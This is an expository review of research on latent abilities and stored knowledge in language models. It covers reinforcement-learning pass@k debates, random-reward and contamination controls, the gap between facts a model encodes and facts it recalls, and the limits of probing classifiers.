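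Other experiments found that doing individual steps reliably is not enough for a model to learn to combine them. In *Select and Improve* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a model on separate algebra problems and then used reinforcement learning on chains of three to five of them. The model improved if the fine-tuning had included some two-part chains, but otherwise it did not improve at all, even though it had the individual skills. Similarly, *OMEGA* (2025) reports that training on greatest common divisors and on polynomial roots did not improve performance on problems that combine them.

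A plausible reason for the difference is that the models in the invented algebras could already carry a result from one step to the next, as in any long calculation, and lacked only accuracy. Models that cannot yet chain steps seem to need examples of chaining, though a few can help a lot. In *Composition-RL* (2026), training on two-part problems raised a 4-billion-weight model's score on three-part problems from 40.3% to 69.4%. So a short training signal can join parts that the model had never joined, a possibility that the argument from smallness does not account for.

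### The dispute over reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has made models much better at mathematics and programming, but researchers disagree about whether it creates new reasoning abilities. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after this training. They gave each model k attempts at a problem and counted it as solved if any attempt was correct, a measure called pass@k. If the training creates abilities, the trained model should solve problems that the original model can't solve even with many attempts.

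Yue and colleagues found that the trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the untrained models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts, in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. On one mathematics test, an untrained model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, a set of difficult competition problems, the untrained model solved almost all the problems that the trained model solved. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training makes models better at finding solutions they could already produce.

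Distillation, or training a model on solutions written by a stronger model, served as a positive control for the comparison. It raised the model's score at every number of attempts, so the measure can detect new abilities.

Guessing can inflate a model's success rate when it gets many attempts at each question. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed at random would have a 23% chance of hitting the right one within 256 attempts and a 64% chance within 1,024. The problem is far worse for multiple-choice questions, where sixteen random guesses among four options include the right one 99% of the time, so *INFUSER* (2026) leaves them out of such comparisons. Untrained models may benefit most from guessing because their answers vary more.

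Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved. On GSM8K, the untrained model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6, but this sample is very small. The programming results show the same pattern and are stronger evidence, because a program that passes a full set of tests is almost never a lucky guess.

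So guessing doesn't explain the result, but one success in a thousand attempts doesn't show that an ability was ready. The five-step problem above, with its 0.24% success rate, has a 92% chance of being solved within 1,024 attempts but only a 27% chance within 128. Yue and colleagues would probably count it as within the untrained model's reach, while Wang and colleagues class it as beyond the model's capability. Both descriptions fit a model that has the component skills and occasionally combines them by luck. Some of the dispute is about how often a model must succeed to count as having an ability.

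### What later work found

The 2025 paper *ProRL* challenged Yue's conclusion. According to the summary of *ProRL* by Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning can expand the range of problems a model can solve.

In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) then explained why the score at 256 attempts can fall even when a model learns something new. A problem that the model solves 2% of the time already has a 99.4% chance of being solved within 256 attempts, so further practice on it can barely raise that score. But practice also concentrates the model on the solutions it already produces most often, and it may stop producing rare ones that other problems need. Most of standard training goes to problems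 the model can already solve. Chen and colleagues also tracked the problems that a model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during standard training, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of others.

They also tried a method that concentrates on problems the model solved rarely or never in eight attempts. The figures are percentages of problems solved within 256 attempts.

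| Test | Before training | Standard training (REINFORCE) | Training focused on unsolved problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 96.2% | 92.0% | 96.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 78.5% | 68.7% | 78.5% |
| MinervaMath | 80.9% | 72.4% | 81.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 53.3% | 50.0% | 63.3% |

The losses are clearly avoidable. The evidence of gains is weaker, because scores on three of the four tests hardly changed and the ten-point gain on AIME 2025 is three problems out of thirty, with answers a model can guess.

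Cai and colleagues found much larger gains, but their models had outside help. The common form of reinforcement learning compares each attempt's reward with the average for the same problem. If every attempt fails, the rewards don't differ, so the model learns nothing from the hardest problems. The researchers gave each model a teacher's worked solutions to about 60 problems near the limit of what it could solve, then trained it with reinforcement learning. The score at 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 points across five models, whereas ordinary training lowered it by 0.5.

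Of 538 cases in which a model had failed a problem before training, 226 became solvable, while only 38 cases went from solved to failed. Luck alone would have moved similar numbers in both directions, so the improvement is real, but it is less clear what improved. One of the five models, which its developers had built for reasoning, solved only 15.2% of MATH-500 on its first attempt before the extra training. This suspiciously low score suggests that some models were failing to finish or present their answers properly. Training on sixty worked solutions could fix that without teaching the models any new mathematics.

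Controlled experiments show most clearly when reinforcement learning extends what a model can do. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL* (2025) used models whose pretraining data was chosen exactly. Reinforcement learning raised their score with 128 attempts per problem only if pretraining had left room for improvement and the new problems were difficult but not out of reach. This is consistent with the models already having parts of the ability. A model must sometimes succeed to get a useful reward, but it has little left to gain if it nearly always does.

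Evidence from inside the networks is mixed. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features whose link to reasoning was near zero early in training and clear by the end, and interprets them as newly built. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that training changed which outputs a model tends to produce but not how it represents arithmetic errors. Both findings could be true. Most of the experiments in this dispute used models with 32 billion weights or fewer, so they can't establish a limit on what much longer training could do for much larger models.

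### Random rewards and leaked tests

Researchers can make sure that training doesn't teach a task by removing the information about which answers are right. Rulin Shao and colleagues did this and found that some models still improved at mathematics, even when the rewards were random or favoured wrong answers. This looked like strong evidence that the models already had the ability before this training.

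Much of the ability that training seemed to reveal in Qwen models turned out to be memorized test problems and answers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) traces the models' gains on MATH-500, a standard math test, to problems they had already seen in training. On a new test that could not have leaked, only correct rewards gave consistent improvements. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) finds the same pattern of memorization in two Qwen models but not in Llama or OLMo. After training with spurious rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B became better at completing MATH-500 problems from partial prompts, but not problems from a leak-free test.

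Leaked tests may also have affected the 13-number result. Morris and colleagues found that Qwen models needed roughly a tenth as many trained numbers as Llama models to reach the same score, and they acknowledge that Qwen may already have been trained on similar problems.

Leaks can't explain every such gain. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, used newly generated arithmetic problems and saved copies of OLMo 2 7B from different points in its original training. They proved that if a coin toss decides each reward, the rewards carry no information about correctness. One copy trained with such rewards still improved by an average of 26.8 points across eight runs, from a starting score of 13.5%. Four of the runs ended between 59.0% and 77.5%, and the others gained far less.

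The prompt mattered too. In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens. As long as the instruction to solve a mathematics problem remained, the best of 32 runs went from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. Without the instruction, no run ever scored above 23%. The instruction contains no arithmetic, so it must have prompted behaviour that the model had already learned, which the random rewards then happened to strengthen. (Picking the best of 32 runs supplies only five bits.)

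### Telling the three states apart

| Test | Ready | Present in parts | Quick to learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many attempts at a task the model can't guess | Some succeed | Single steps succeed, the whole rarely does | Some steps fail every time |
| Training with random rewards | May help a lot | Should help little | Should not help |
| Training with correct rewards but no worked solutions | Helps quickly | Helps if the whole sometimes succeeds | Helps little until the model has examples |
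| Learning curve | Jumps, then levels off | Rises as the steps become reliable or the model practises joining them | Rises with the number of examples |

The saved copies of OLMo 2 nearly allow this comparison on a single model. After 34 billion tokens of pretraining, neither correct nor random rewards raised its arithmetic score by more than about half a point on average. That early copy is a good negative control because it shows that the training procedure can't create the ability by itself. At the end of pretraining, after 3,896 billion tokens, the model still scored only 2.5%, but correct rewards now added an average of 79.5 points, while random ones added only 4.3. The rewards included no worked solutions and could only strengthen what the model already produced occasionally, so the parts of the ability were probably present. After another 5 billion tokens of more specialized text,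 random rewards also worked, as one would expect if the ability was nearly ready.

A test score before training would not have shown most of this. Two other copies both scored 3.5% before training, but their best scores after the same training with correct rewards were 8.5% and 55%.

A model's failure to improve under random rewards is weak evidence that it lacks the ability. Of twelve copies of the model saved during the specialized stage of training, only three gained more than ten points on average, and one lost 11.8. The ability is unlikely to have come and gone that often, so the procedure must often miss it.

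A negative control can also use the same model on a different task. After 462 billion tokens, training with correct rewards brought OLMo 2 to 97.5% on looking up invented facts but only 8.5% on arithmetic. The training procedure worked on the lookup task, so the failure at arithmetic more likely reflects something the model lacked. No model can have memorized the answers to questions about invented facts or invented algebras, but a task with few possible answers still needs a correction for guessing (chance on the lookup task was 25%).

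Learning curves help separate an ability the model already has from one it is still acquiring. Vergara-Browne and colleagues got 72.2% on GSM8K from OLMo 3 32B with a 545-byte program and 78.4% with one of about 150 kilobytes, and much larger programs hardly improved on that. The early jump suggests that the model already had most of the ability. The results for SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, look much more like learning, because its score kept rising until the program reached about 6 gigabytes and even then was only 58.4%.

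Many training curves reflect both revealed and created abilities, because a model may fix its answer format first and learn mathematics afterwards. In experiments by Morris and colleagues, training 392 parameters gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B about 83% of the improvement on GSM8K that came from training all of its weights. On the much harder AIME 2024, it gave only half of the improvement from full training.

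## Facts a model has encoded but does not recall

Language models store some facts in their weights that they don't give when asked. Human memory has a similar gap. A person who can't think of an acquaintance's name may remember it an hour later, so failing to recall it is poor evidence of having lost it. Psychologists call a memory available if the person still stores it, and accessible if the person can retrieve it at that moment.

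### Availability and accessibility in human memory

Tulving and Pearlstone (1966), in *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, tested the distinction on 929 high-school students in the Toronto area. The students heard lists of 12, 24 or 48 words, with a category name before each word or small group of words, such as "crimes" before "treason" and "theft". Half then wrote the words they remembered on blank lines, and the other half wrote them on a sheet that listed the category names. Both groups had heard the lists in the same way, so a difference in recall between them had to come from retrieval.

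The category names clearly helped on eight of the nine lists. On the list of 48 words from 48 categories, the names more than doubled recall, adding an average of 19.8 words. But a student who sees "crimes" might write "theft" without remembering it. Tulving and Pearlstone used published data on word associations to estimate that such a guess would match a word on the list about 6.5% of the time. At that rate, one guess in each of the 48 categories would produce only about three correct words.

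In a second test, the students who had started with blank lines received the category names and recalled more words. Having another try does not explain the improvement, because students who had the names both times averaged 21.17 words on the first test and 21.20 on the second.

The students had therefore stored many words that they couldn't retrieve unaided. The experiment can't show whether they had also stored the words they missed even with the category names. Koriat (2000) describes a later experiment in which people tried to recall the same list three times in a row and remembered only about half of the words all three times.

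Most psychologists seem to have believed that people never lose memories, only access to them, when Elizabeth and Geoffrey Loftus published "On the Permanence of Stored Information in the Human Brain" in 1980. According to PAR, a publisher of psychological tests, 84% of the psychologists the Loftuses surveyed and 69% of other people agreed that memory is permanent and that hypnosis or other special techniques could eventually recover lost details. Some of the supposed evidence came from the surgeon Wilder Penfield, whose patients sometimes reported vivid scenes when he stimulated their brains with an electric current.

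Loftus and Loftus objected that such reports may not be memories of real events. Under hypnosis, in therapy or during brain stimulation, people may build a scene from fragments of past experience or make it up on the spot. Even a genuine recovered memory shows only that that memory survived, not that all memories do. Checking a recovered memory requires a record of what the person experienced. Such records rarely exist for people, but researchers can choose exactly what a language model trains on.

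### Facts that models can recite but not use

In *The Reversal Curse* (2024), Lukas Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned models on invented statements such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*", then asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*. The models failed, and they gave the right name no higher a probability than a random one. Real facts show the same pattern. GPT-4 correctly answered 79% of questions like "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?", but only 33% of questions that named the parent and asked for the child.

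A likely cause is that models learn by predicting the next token. Training on the sentence about Hawthorne makes the title more probable after the name, but not the name after the title. So a model can fail a reversed question about a fact that it would state correctly in the original order.

In *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.1, Knowledge Storage and Extraction* (2023), Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained models on biographies of invented people, which gave details such as each person's birthplace, university and employer. They then fine-tuned the models to answer questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half. Models trained on only one biography per person could reproduce the biographies but could answer hardly any of the test questions. Models trained on several biographies of each person, with different wording and sentence order, answered most of the test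 questions.

The models could answer questions about the first half, so they had learned the question format, and they could recite the details, so they had stored them. Allen-Zhu and Li argue that a single fixed text lets a model predict the employer from all the words before it, so the model never has to link the employer to the person's name. Varied texts force it to make that link, because the name is the main thing they have in common. They supported this explanation with classifiers trained on the models' internal activity.

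O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, found something similar with invented facts such as "Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C". They trained small Qwen3 models either on one repeated sentence or on 24 varied examples, then asked questions such as whether a Zorvathine vessel could hold liquid nitrogen. After training on the repeated sentence, models often stated the fact without drawing the right conclusion. Their scores were 26 to 28 points higher when the graders accepted any answer that contained the fact than when they required the conclusion. With varied examples, the difference was only 3 to 4 points. Eight times as much training on the repeated sentence brought no consistent improvement on such questions, so too little training alone doesn't explain the failures.

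### How much large models encode and recall

Experiments with invented facts are easier to control, but they don't show how often a large commercial model fails to recall a real fact that it stores. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) estimated this using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and 13 models from Google and OpenAI.

One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson helped to form the Scottish band Love and Money. To test whether a model had encoded it, the researchers gave the model the Wikipedia text up to just before Paterson's name and had it continue. In a second version, they replaced the unfinished sentence with a question. To test whether the model knew the fact, they left out the passage and asked four ordinary questions. Two asked for the bassist's name, with different wording, and two asked which band Paterson had formed with three former members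 of Friends Again.

Each model answered every question eight times. For a question q, let

g(q) = correct answers / (correct answers + incorrect answers)

A fact counts as encoded if g(q) is above 0.5 for at least one of the two passage tests, and as known if g(q) is above 0.5 for all four ordinary questions. For the passage tests, the researchers switched off reasoning (writing out intermediate steps before answering) so that models would be less able to work out the answer from other facts. They asked the ordinary questions both with and without reasoning.

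| Model | Encoded | Encoded and known without reasoning | Encoded but known only with reasoning | Encoded but not known even with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1% | 72.2% | 14.9% | 10.9% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.6% | 21.5% | 12.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6% | 65.7% | 10.3% | 19.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 36.2% | 8.6% | 31.6% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 13.0% |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, among the strongest models of the time, had encoded nearly all the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them.

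A wrong answer is therefore stronger evidence of missing knowledge in some models than in others. When GPT-5, answering without reasoning, failed at least one of the four ordinary questions about a fact, it had still encoded the fact in about 88% of cases. For the smaller Gemma 3 1B, the figure was about 14%.

Part of the gap comes from the definitions, because a model counts as having encoded a fact if it passes one test, but as knowing it only if it passes all four. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts when only the two questions in the original direction counted, but about 65% when the two reversed questions counted too. The wording of the questions made no significant difference.

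Recall was also worse for obscure subjects. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from the most visited fifth. But it recalled only 63.3% of the encoded facts from the least visited pages, compared with 84.6% from the most visited.

Calderon and colleagues also propose a new explanation for the reversal curse. Nearly all the models did worse on reversed questions, but the gap disappeared when the questions were multiple-choice. They conclude that the models have learned the association in both directions and fail to recall it in only one. That doesn't follow, because the options include the name of the right band, so a model can pick it by using the forward link from the band Love and Money to Paterson, even if it has no backward link from Paterson to the band. In Berglund's experiment, the right name was no more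 probable than a random one, so the backward link seems to have been missing altogether. The multiple-choice scores are still evidence that the fact is in the weights in some form.

Reasoning recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts that models trained to reason could not recall directly, but less than 20% of the facts they had not encoded. These models also gave the right answer more consistently with reasoning, which would not happen if reasoning only made their answers more varied and so more likely to include a lucky guess. It is harder to tell whether the models retrieved the facts or deduced them. The researchers favour retrieval because none of the facts requires several steps to work out, and writing down related details may give a model the kind of cue that helped Tulving and Pearlstone's students. However, encoded facts may also be easier to deduce or guess, which would explain some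 of the difference in recovery.

### Could the passage give the answer away?

These results all depend on the passage tests, which give the model an average of 116 words of context. A strong model might complete a passage correctly without having stored the fact. Calderon and colleagues tried to prevent this by having Gemini 2.5 Pro reject ambiguous or guessable completions, which removed almost two thirds of the candidates.

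The screening was not especially strict. The instructions to Gemini gave "first modern Olympics" as an example of a suitably difficult completion for a passage about an ancient stadium in Athens that, after its restoration, hosted the opening and closing ceremonies of an event. Anyone with a little general knowledge could guess that answer from the passage. The researchers report no test on facts that the models could not have seen, such as events after their training. This negative control would have directly measured how often a model can guess the answer from the passage alone.

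The smallest model provides a rough substitute. Gemma 3 1B passed for only 14.3% of the facts, so a weak model can't guess more than that. GPT-5 is a much better guesser, but a calculation shows how much guessing would matter. GPT-5 failed the passage tests on 4.7% of the facts. Suppose that it always passes on facts it stores, and guesses a share g of the others correctly. The facts it passed by guessing then make up

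4.7% × g / (1 − g)

of the total. If g is 14%, they are 0.8% of all facts, and if g is 50%, they are 4.7%. Both are small compared with the 33.7% that GPT-5 appeared to have encoded but did not recall without reasoning. Guessing could explain half of that group only if g were nearly 80%. The finding that GPT-5 often fails to recall what it stores is therefore fairly safe, but the claim that it has encoded 95% of the facts is less so. With g at 50%, the true figure would be about 91%.

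The passage tests seem to miss few encoded facts. In every model, fewer than 0.5% of the facts passed all four ordinary questions without reasoning but failed the passage tests. This is a rough positive control, but an easy one, because the models readily recall these facts.

### Facts that later training seems to overwrite

A model can also lose the ability to recall a fact it once gave correctly. O'Neill and colleagues taught a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model twenty invented facts in sequence, updating its weights each time, and then tested it on the first nineteen. The model answered 1% of the questions correctly when every fact had been taught as a repeated sentence, compared with 46% when varied examples had been used throughout.

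The difference came almost entirely from how they taught the later facts. In another experiment, they taught one fact and then ten more. When the later ten were repeated sentences, the model correctly answered 8–9% of the questions about the first fact, however it had learned that fact. When the later ten were varied examples, it correctly answered 44–48%. So poor learning of the first fact doesn't explain the failure. The repeated sentences may do more damage because they change the weights more.

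To see whether anything remained of the forgotten facts, O'Neill and colleagues measured the probability p that the model gave to a standard statement of each fact. They calculated how much of the original gain had survived:

share retained = (log p at the end − log p before) / (log p just after learning − log p before)

In 54 cases, the model learned a fact from a repeated sentence and later failed every question about it. In the median case, it retained 69% of the increase in the statement's log-probability. At that rate, a statement that learning had made a million times more probable would still be about 14,000 times more probable than at the start.

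Newer facts seem to have interfered with recall of older ones, since 225 of the 327 wrong answers about forgotten facts contained material from a fact the model had learned later. General damage to the model probably doesn't fully explain the forgetting. After the model had been taught twenty facts with varied examples, its average score on unrelated tasks had fallen from 81.0% to 62.3%, but it could still answer 77.4% of questions about the facts when the researchers put them back in the prompt.

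If the 69% reflects traces of the particular facts, it rules out the simplest account, in which later training erases everything the model had learned about earlier facts. But twenty rounds of training on short statements about strange inventions may make any such statement more probable, including one the model has never seen. O'Neill and colleagues do not report measuring this for facts they had not taught, though they had twenty such facts for another test. The traces may also preserve only a sentence's wording, not anything the model could use to answer a question. The researchers acknowledge that they have not shown that the forgotten facts can be recovered.

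### Forgotten texts recovered with random noise

Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, recovered texts that a model seemed to have forgotten. They mainly studied Pythia 1B, which has saved copies from many points in its training. They chose passages that appeared only once in the training data and that a compression program could not shrink much. For each passage, they gave the model 32 tokens and counted how many token edits would turn its continuation into the true next 64.

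The model's ability to reproduce some passages came and went during training. At one point, its continuation of a passage was more than 50 edits away from the true text, and within the next 10,000 training steps it was fewer than 10 edits away, apparently without further training on that passage. Duan and colleagues suspected that the weights had stored these passages all along, and that further training had merely perturbed the weights into a state where the model could reproduce them.

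They tested this by adding a small random number to every weight. The changes were about as large as those that ordinary training makes, according to an earlier version of the study, *Uncovering Latent Memories* (Duan, Khona and colleagues, 2024). They made 200 noisy copies of the model and kept the best continuation of each passage. The copies often came close to the true text of the passages that had later reappeared, but not to the text of passages that the model had seen but never memorized, or had not yet seen.

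This procedure changes the weights, as fine-tuning does, but it can't teach the model the text, because the noise is unrelated to the passage. The researchers supply information only by choosing the best of 200 copies, which amounts to fewer than eight bits. A 64-token passage that resists compression contains far more, so most of the text must have come from the original weights, either as a stored passage or as something the model could largely predict.

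The controls do not fully rule out the possibility that the model predicted the passages rather than recalled them. One example in the published paper is a stock reply from a chat-room bot, and the earlier version includes a standard Creative Commons licence notice. The model may have learned such formulaic text from many similar documents. The researchers removed passages that shared a run of 30 or more tokens with other training text, but passages with near-copies elsewhere could have passed this filter. A better control would use unseen passages that are equally formulaic. The researchers also chose passages that they knew would reappear, so their results show that some seemingly forgotten passages survive, but not what share of them do.

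Duan and colleagues also tried to recover the passages by ordinary sampling, with 200 attempts at each of four randomness settings. This did not reliably work, even though the noisy copies produced the same passages. Eight hundred failed attempts would be weaker evidence that the model no longer stored the text than they seem, because they all used the same unaltered weights and so were far from independent.

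## What can be read from a network's internal activity

A fact that a model fails to recall may still show up in its internal activity, the numbers it computes before it answers. A language model processes text in layers, each of which computes a new list of numbers, often thousands long, for every token. The lists at the last layer determine the probabilities of the next token. This activity depends on the prompt as well as the model's weights, which stay the same from one prompt to the next.

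Researchers usually read this activity with a probe, a small classifier that they train for the purpose. They run the network on texts whose labels they already know, such as sentences in which someone has marked each word's part of speech, and record the activity at a chosen layer and token. They then train the probe to predict the labels from the activity, without changing the network's weights, and test it on new texts. The simplest kind is a linear probe:

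ŷ = softmax(Wh + b)

Here h is the recorded activity, W and b are numbers the probe learns, and the softmax function turns the results into a probability for each label. A more powerful probe uses a small neural network to predict the label from h.

### Why a successful probe is ambiguous

If a probe correctly predicts the part of speech of 97% of words from a network's activity, the network may have computed the parts of speech, or the probe may have learned them from its own training labels. In the second case, the probe would need the activity only to identify each word, because it would have learned from the labels that "dog", for example, is usually a noun.

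Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn in this way. They took a real task with 45 part-of-speech labels and built a control task by giving each distinct word a random label, the same one wherever the word appears. The network can't have learned these labels, so a probe can predict them only by memorizing them. They define

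selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

For the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model, they found:

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The largest probe is hardly more accurate than the linear probe on the real task but far better at memorizing meaningless labels, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Low selectivity shows that a probe could have memorized the real labels, not that it did.

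A probe can also succeed because the property is evident from the text itself. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) discusses a probe meant to detect whether a model had trained on a given text. On one set of encyclopedia articles, the probe reached an AUC of about 0.70. AUC is the probability that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. But the articles from the training data were older than the others, and a classifier can tell such groups apart by topic and style without using the model. When both groups came from the same dataset, the probe's AUC was 0.54 for texts the model had trained on once and 0.52 for texts it had trained on twice.

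Information theory gives a more general objection. A network with fixed weights computes its activity h from the text x, and no computation can add information about a property z that the text didn't contain:

I(z; h) ≤ I(z; x)

If the activity preserves the whole text, a powerful enough probe with enough training data can recover anything the text determines. This would be true even of a network with random weights, as long as it lost nothing. Belinkov's review of the debate, *Probing Classifiers* (2021), describes two responses. Tiago Pimentel and colleagues argue that the most complex probe gives the best estimate of the information present. Elena Voita and Ivan Titov instead measure how easily a probe can extract the property, using a single score that combines the probe's accuracy and complexity. Ease of extraction seems more useful to measure, since the total amount of information may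 not depend on what the network learned.

The objection is weaker for facts than for grammar. The question "Who wrote this book?" determines its answer in the mathematical sense, because only one answer is right, but no probe can work out the author from the title alone. If the probe's training examples give no clue to the author either, the information must have come from the network's weights. Studies of stored facts should therefore train the probe on some facts and test it on unrelated ones.

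### Decodable, stored, used and known

Information is decodable if a probe can extract it from the network's activity, and stored if it was in the weights before the prompt. The model uses the information if it affects the output. The model knows a fact, in the ordinary sense, if it can answer questions about it correctly regardless of wording. People often treat evidence that a fact is decodable as if it showed that the model knows it.

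If a model has just read that a chemist was born in Ghent, a probe can probably read "Ghent" from its activity, even if no training text mentioned the chemist. The birthplace is then decodable but not stored. Conversely, while a model processes a recipe, its activity may contain no trace of the facts it stores about Belgian chemists.

A network may also not use information that can be decoded from its activity. Belinkov describes an experiment in which he, Abhilasha Ravichander and Eduard Hovy trained models on examples that all had the same value of some property, so the property was useless for the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the models' activity.

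To test for use, researchers have to change the activity and watch the output. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, explain a method called amnesic probing. If w is the direction in which a linear probe finds a yes-or-no property, the researcher replaces the activity h with

h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

which removes the part of h that lies along w. If the model then does worse at a task, the removed information probably mattered. If nothing changes, the model may still have used the information, because it can hold a second copy elsewhere. The removal may also damage other information or leave some of the target behind.

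*Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) describes two probes trained on a model's internal activity, one to predict the right answer and the other to predict the answer the model will choose. Both succeed, and the first is consistently more accurate than the model's own answers. The activity therefore contains information about the right answer that the model doesn't fully use.

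It is less clear whether such signals amount to knowledge. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) compared correct answers with errors that arise when a model relies on a misleading association from its training data. The model's internal activity was largely similar in both cases. They conclude that this activity mainly reflects whether the model is recalling something it learned, not whether the answer is true. A probe that seems to detect truth may therefore be detecting recall, in which case it will classify false associations the model has learned as true with high confidence.

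### The hidden-knowledge study

In *Inside-Out* (2025), Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues made the most careful attempt to show that models store facts they don't express. They tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on roughly 1,700 questions about who someone married, who wrote a book, which company made a product and which label released a record. Each question has one right answer that is hard to guess.

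For every question, they collected the model's most likely answer and 1,000 random samples, and another language model marked each answer right or wrong. If the reference answer was missing, they added it. They then measured knowledge by how well a scoring method S ranks the candidates:

K = (pairs in which S ranks the right answer above the wrong one) / (all pairs of a right and a wrong answer)

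The study compared three scores based on the model's output probabilities with one based on its internal activity. The first output score was the probability that the model generates the answer, and the second was the same probability adjusted for length. The third was the probability that the model would call a proposed answer true when shown it with the question. The internal score came from a linear probe on the model's activity after it had processed the question and the proposed answer. The probe was trained on about 2,000 other questions, screened so that none gave away the test facts.

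The probe beat every output-based score in all twelve combinations of model and question type. On average, its K was 40% higher than that of the best output-based score, with a gap of 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama. (These are relative differences, so a 40% gap could mean 70% of pairs ranked correctly instead of 50%.)

One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76%. In 1,000 samples, Gemma sometimes answered "Volvo" but never gave the reference answer, "Volvo Buses". The probe ranked both correct answers above all four wrong ones. Asking Gemma whether each answer was true ranked five of the eight pairs of correct and wrong answers correctly, and the probability of generating each answer ranked only three correctly. But the probe gave "Volvo Buses" only a 46.5% chance of being right and "Volvo"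 8%, so if it had been used to judge each answer instead of ranking them, it would have rated every answer as probably wrong.

For 56% of questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the correct answer first even though it appeared in none of the samples. The share is 7.2% when counting only questions where the model also gave the reference answer a probability below 1%. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that a model can know an answer perfectly but almost never generate it.

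### Is the knowledge stored but hidden?

The probe receives the true answer as one of the candidates, so the study measures recognition rather than recall. A person who can't name a book's author may still pick the name from a list. Recognition is evidence of storage, since something must connect the question to the right answer, but it requires less information than recall. Picking the true answer from 64 equally plausible candidates takes six bits, while picking an author from a million possible names takes about twenty. The weights might contain enough information to rule out the model's usual mistakes but not enough to produce the name.

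The probe might also have ranked the true answer first because it was plausible, even if the model did not store the fact. The reference answers came from a database and name real people and companies, while some of the model's random samples were presumably garbled or invented, so a probe that favoured real names would often rank the true answer first. One could measure this by adding the true answer to the candidates for a different question of the same type and counting how often the probe ranks it first. However, the probe's positive training examples were the model's own most likely answers, and its negative ones were wrong answers sampled more randomly. That should make the probe favour answers the model tends to give over an answer the model never gives, which makes this explanation less likely.

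Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, show how much such cues can matter. They asked models to write logical conclusions. For a model with 4 billion weights, ten visible features of the answer, such as its length and completeness, predicted correctness with an AUC of 0.947, while a probe on the model's activity reached 0.818. Even in a more tightly controlled task, a probe that judged conclusions with an AUC of 0.962 still scored 0.817 when the researchers removed the premises.

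In that controlled task, Qwen3-0.6B had to answer yes or no to whether a conclusion followed from its premises. It answered yes to all 1,200 conclusions, only half of which were valid. The probe's AUC was 0.964, but much of this information was also in the model's output, since the difference between its scores for "yes" and "no" had an AUC of 0.887. The model always answered yes because that difference never fell below zero. Fitting a single number, the threshold for answering yes, raised accuracy from 50% to 81.0%, and giving the model four worked examples raised it to 81.4%. In a model with 8 billion weights, the probe's AUC advantage over the output scores shrank to 0.008.

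Villuri and colleagues say that most of what earlier work calls hidden knowledge is already in the output scores. Their result gives good reason to distrust studies that compare a probe with a model's bare answers. But a misplaced threshold can't explain the gap that Gekhman and colleagues found, because K depends only on the order of the candidates, and adding the same number to every score doesn't change that order. The four worked examples also mostly moved the threshold, so similar examples might not raise K much.

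Other ways of asking could still narrow the gap. Asking the model whether an answer was true worked better than the other two output-based scores in every setting, and without that prompt Llama's measured gap would have been much larger than 14%. Gekhman and colleagues tested only three output-based scores, with one wording per question, but their definition of hidden knowledge requires the probe to beat every possible one. Letting a model reason before judging might also help. In Villuri's task, reasoning raised accuracy to 90.2%, higher than any threshold had achieved.

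A probe may pick up information that isn't specific to the model being tested. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) compares probes on a model's own activity with probes on other models' activity, all trained to predict whether the first model answers correctly. If another model's activity predicts this equally well, the probe may only be detecting which questions are easy.

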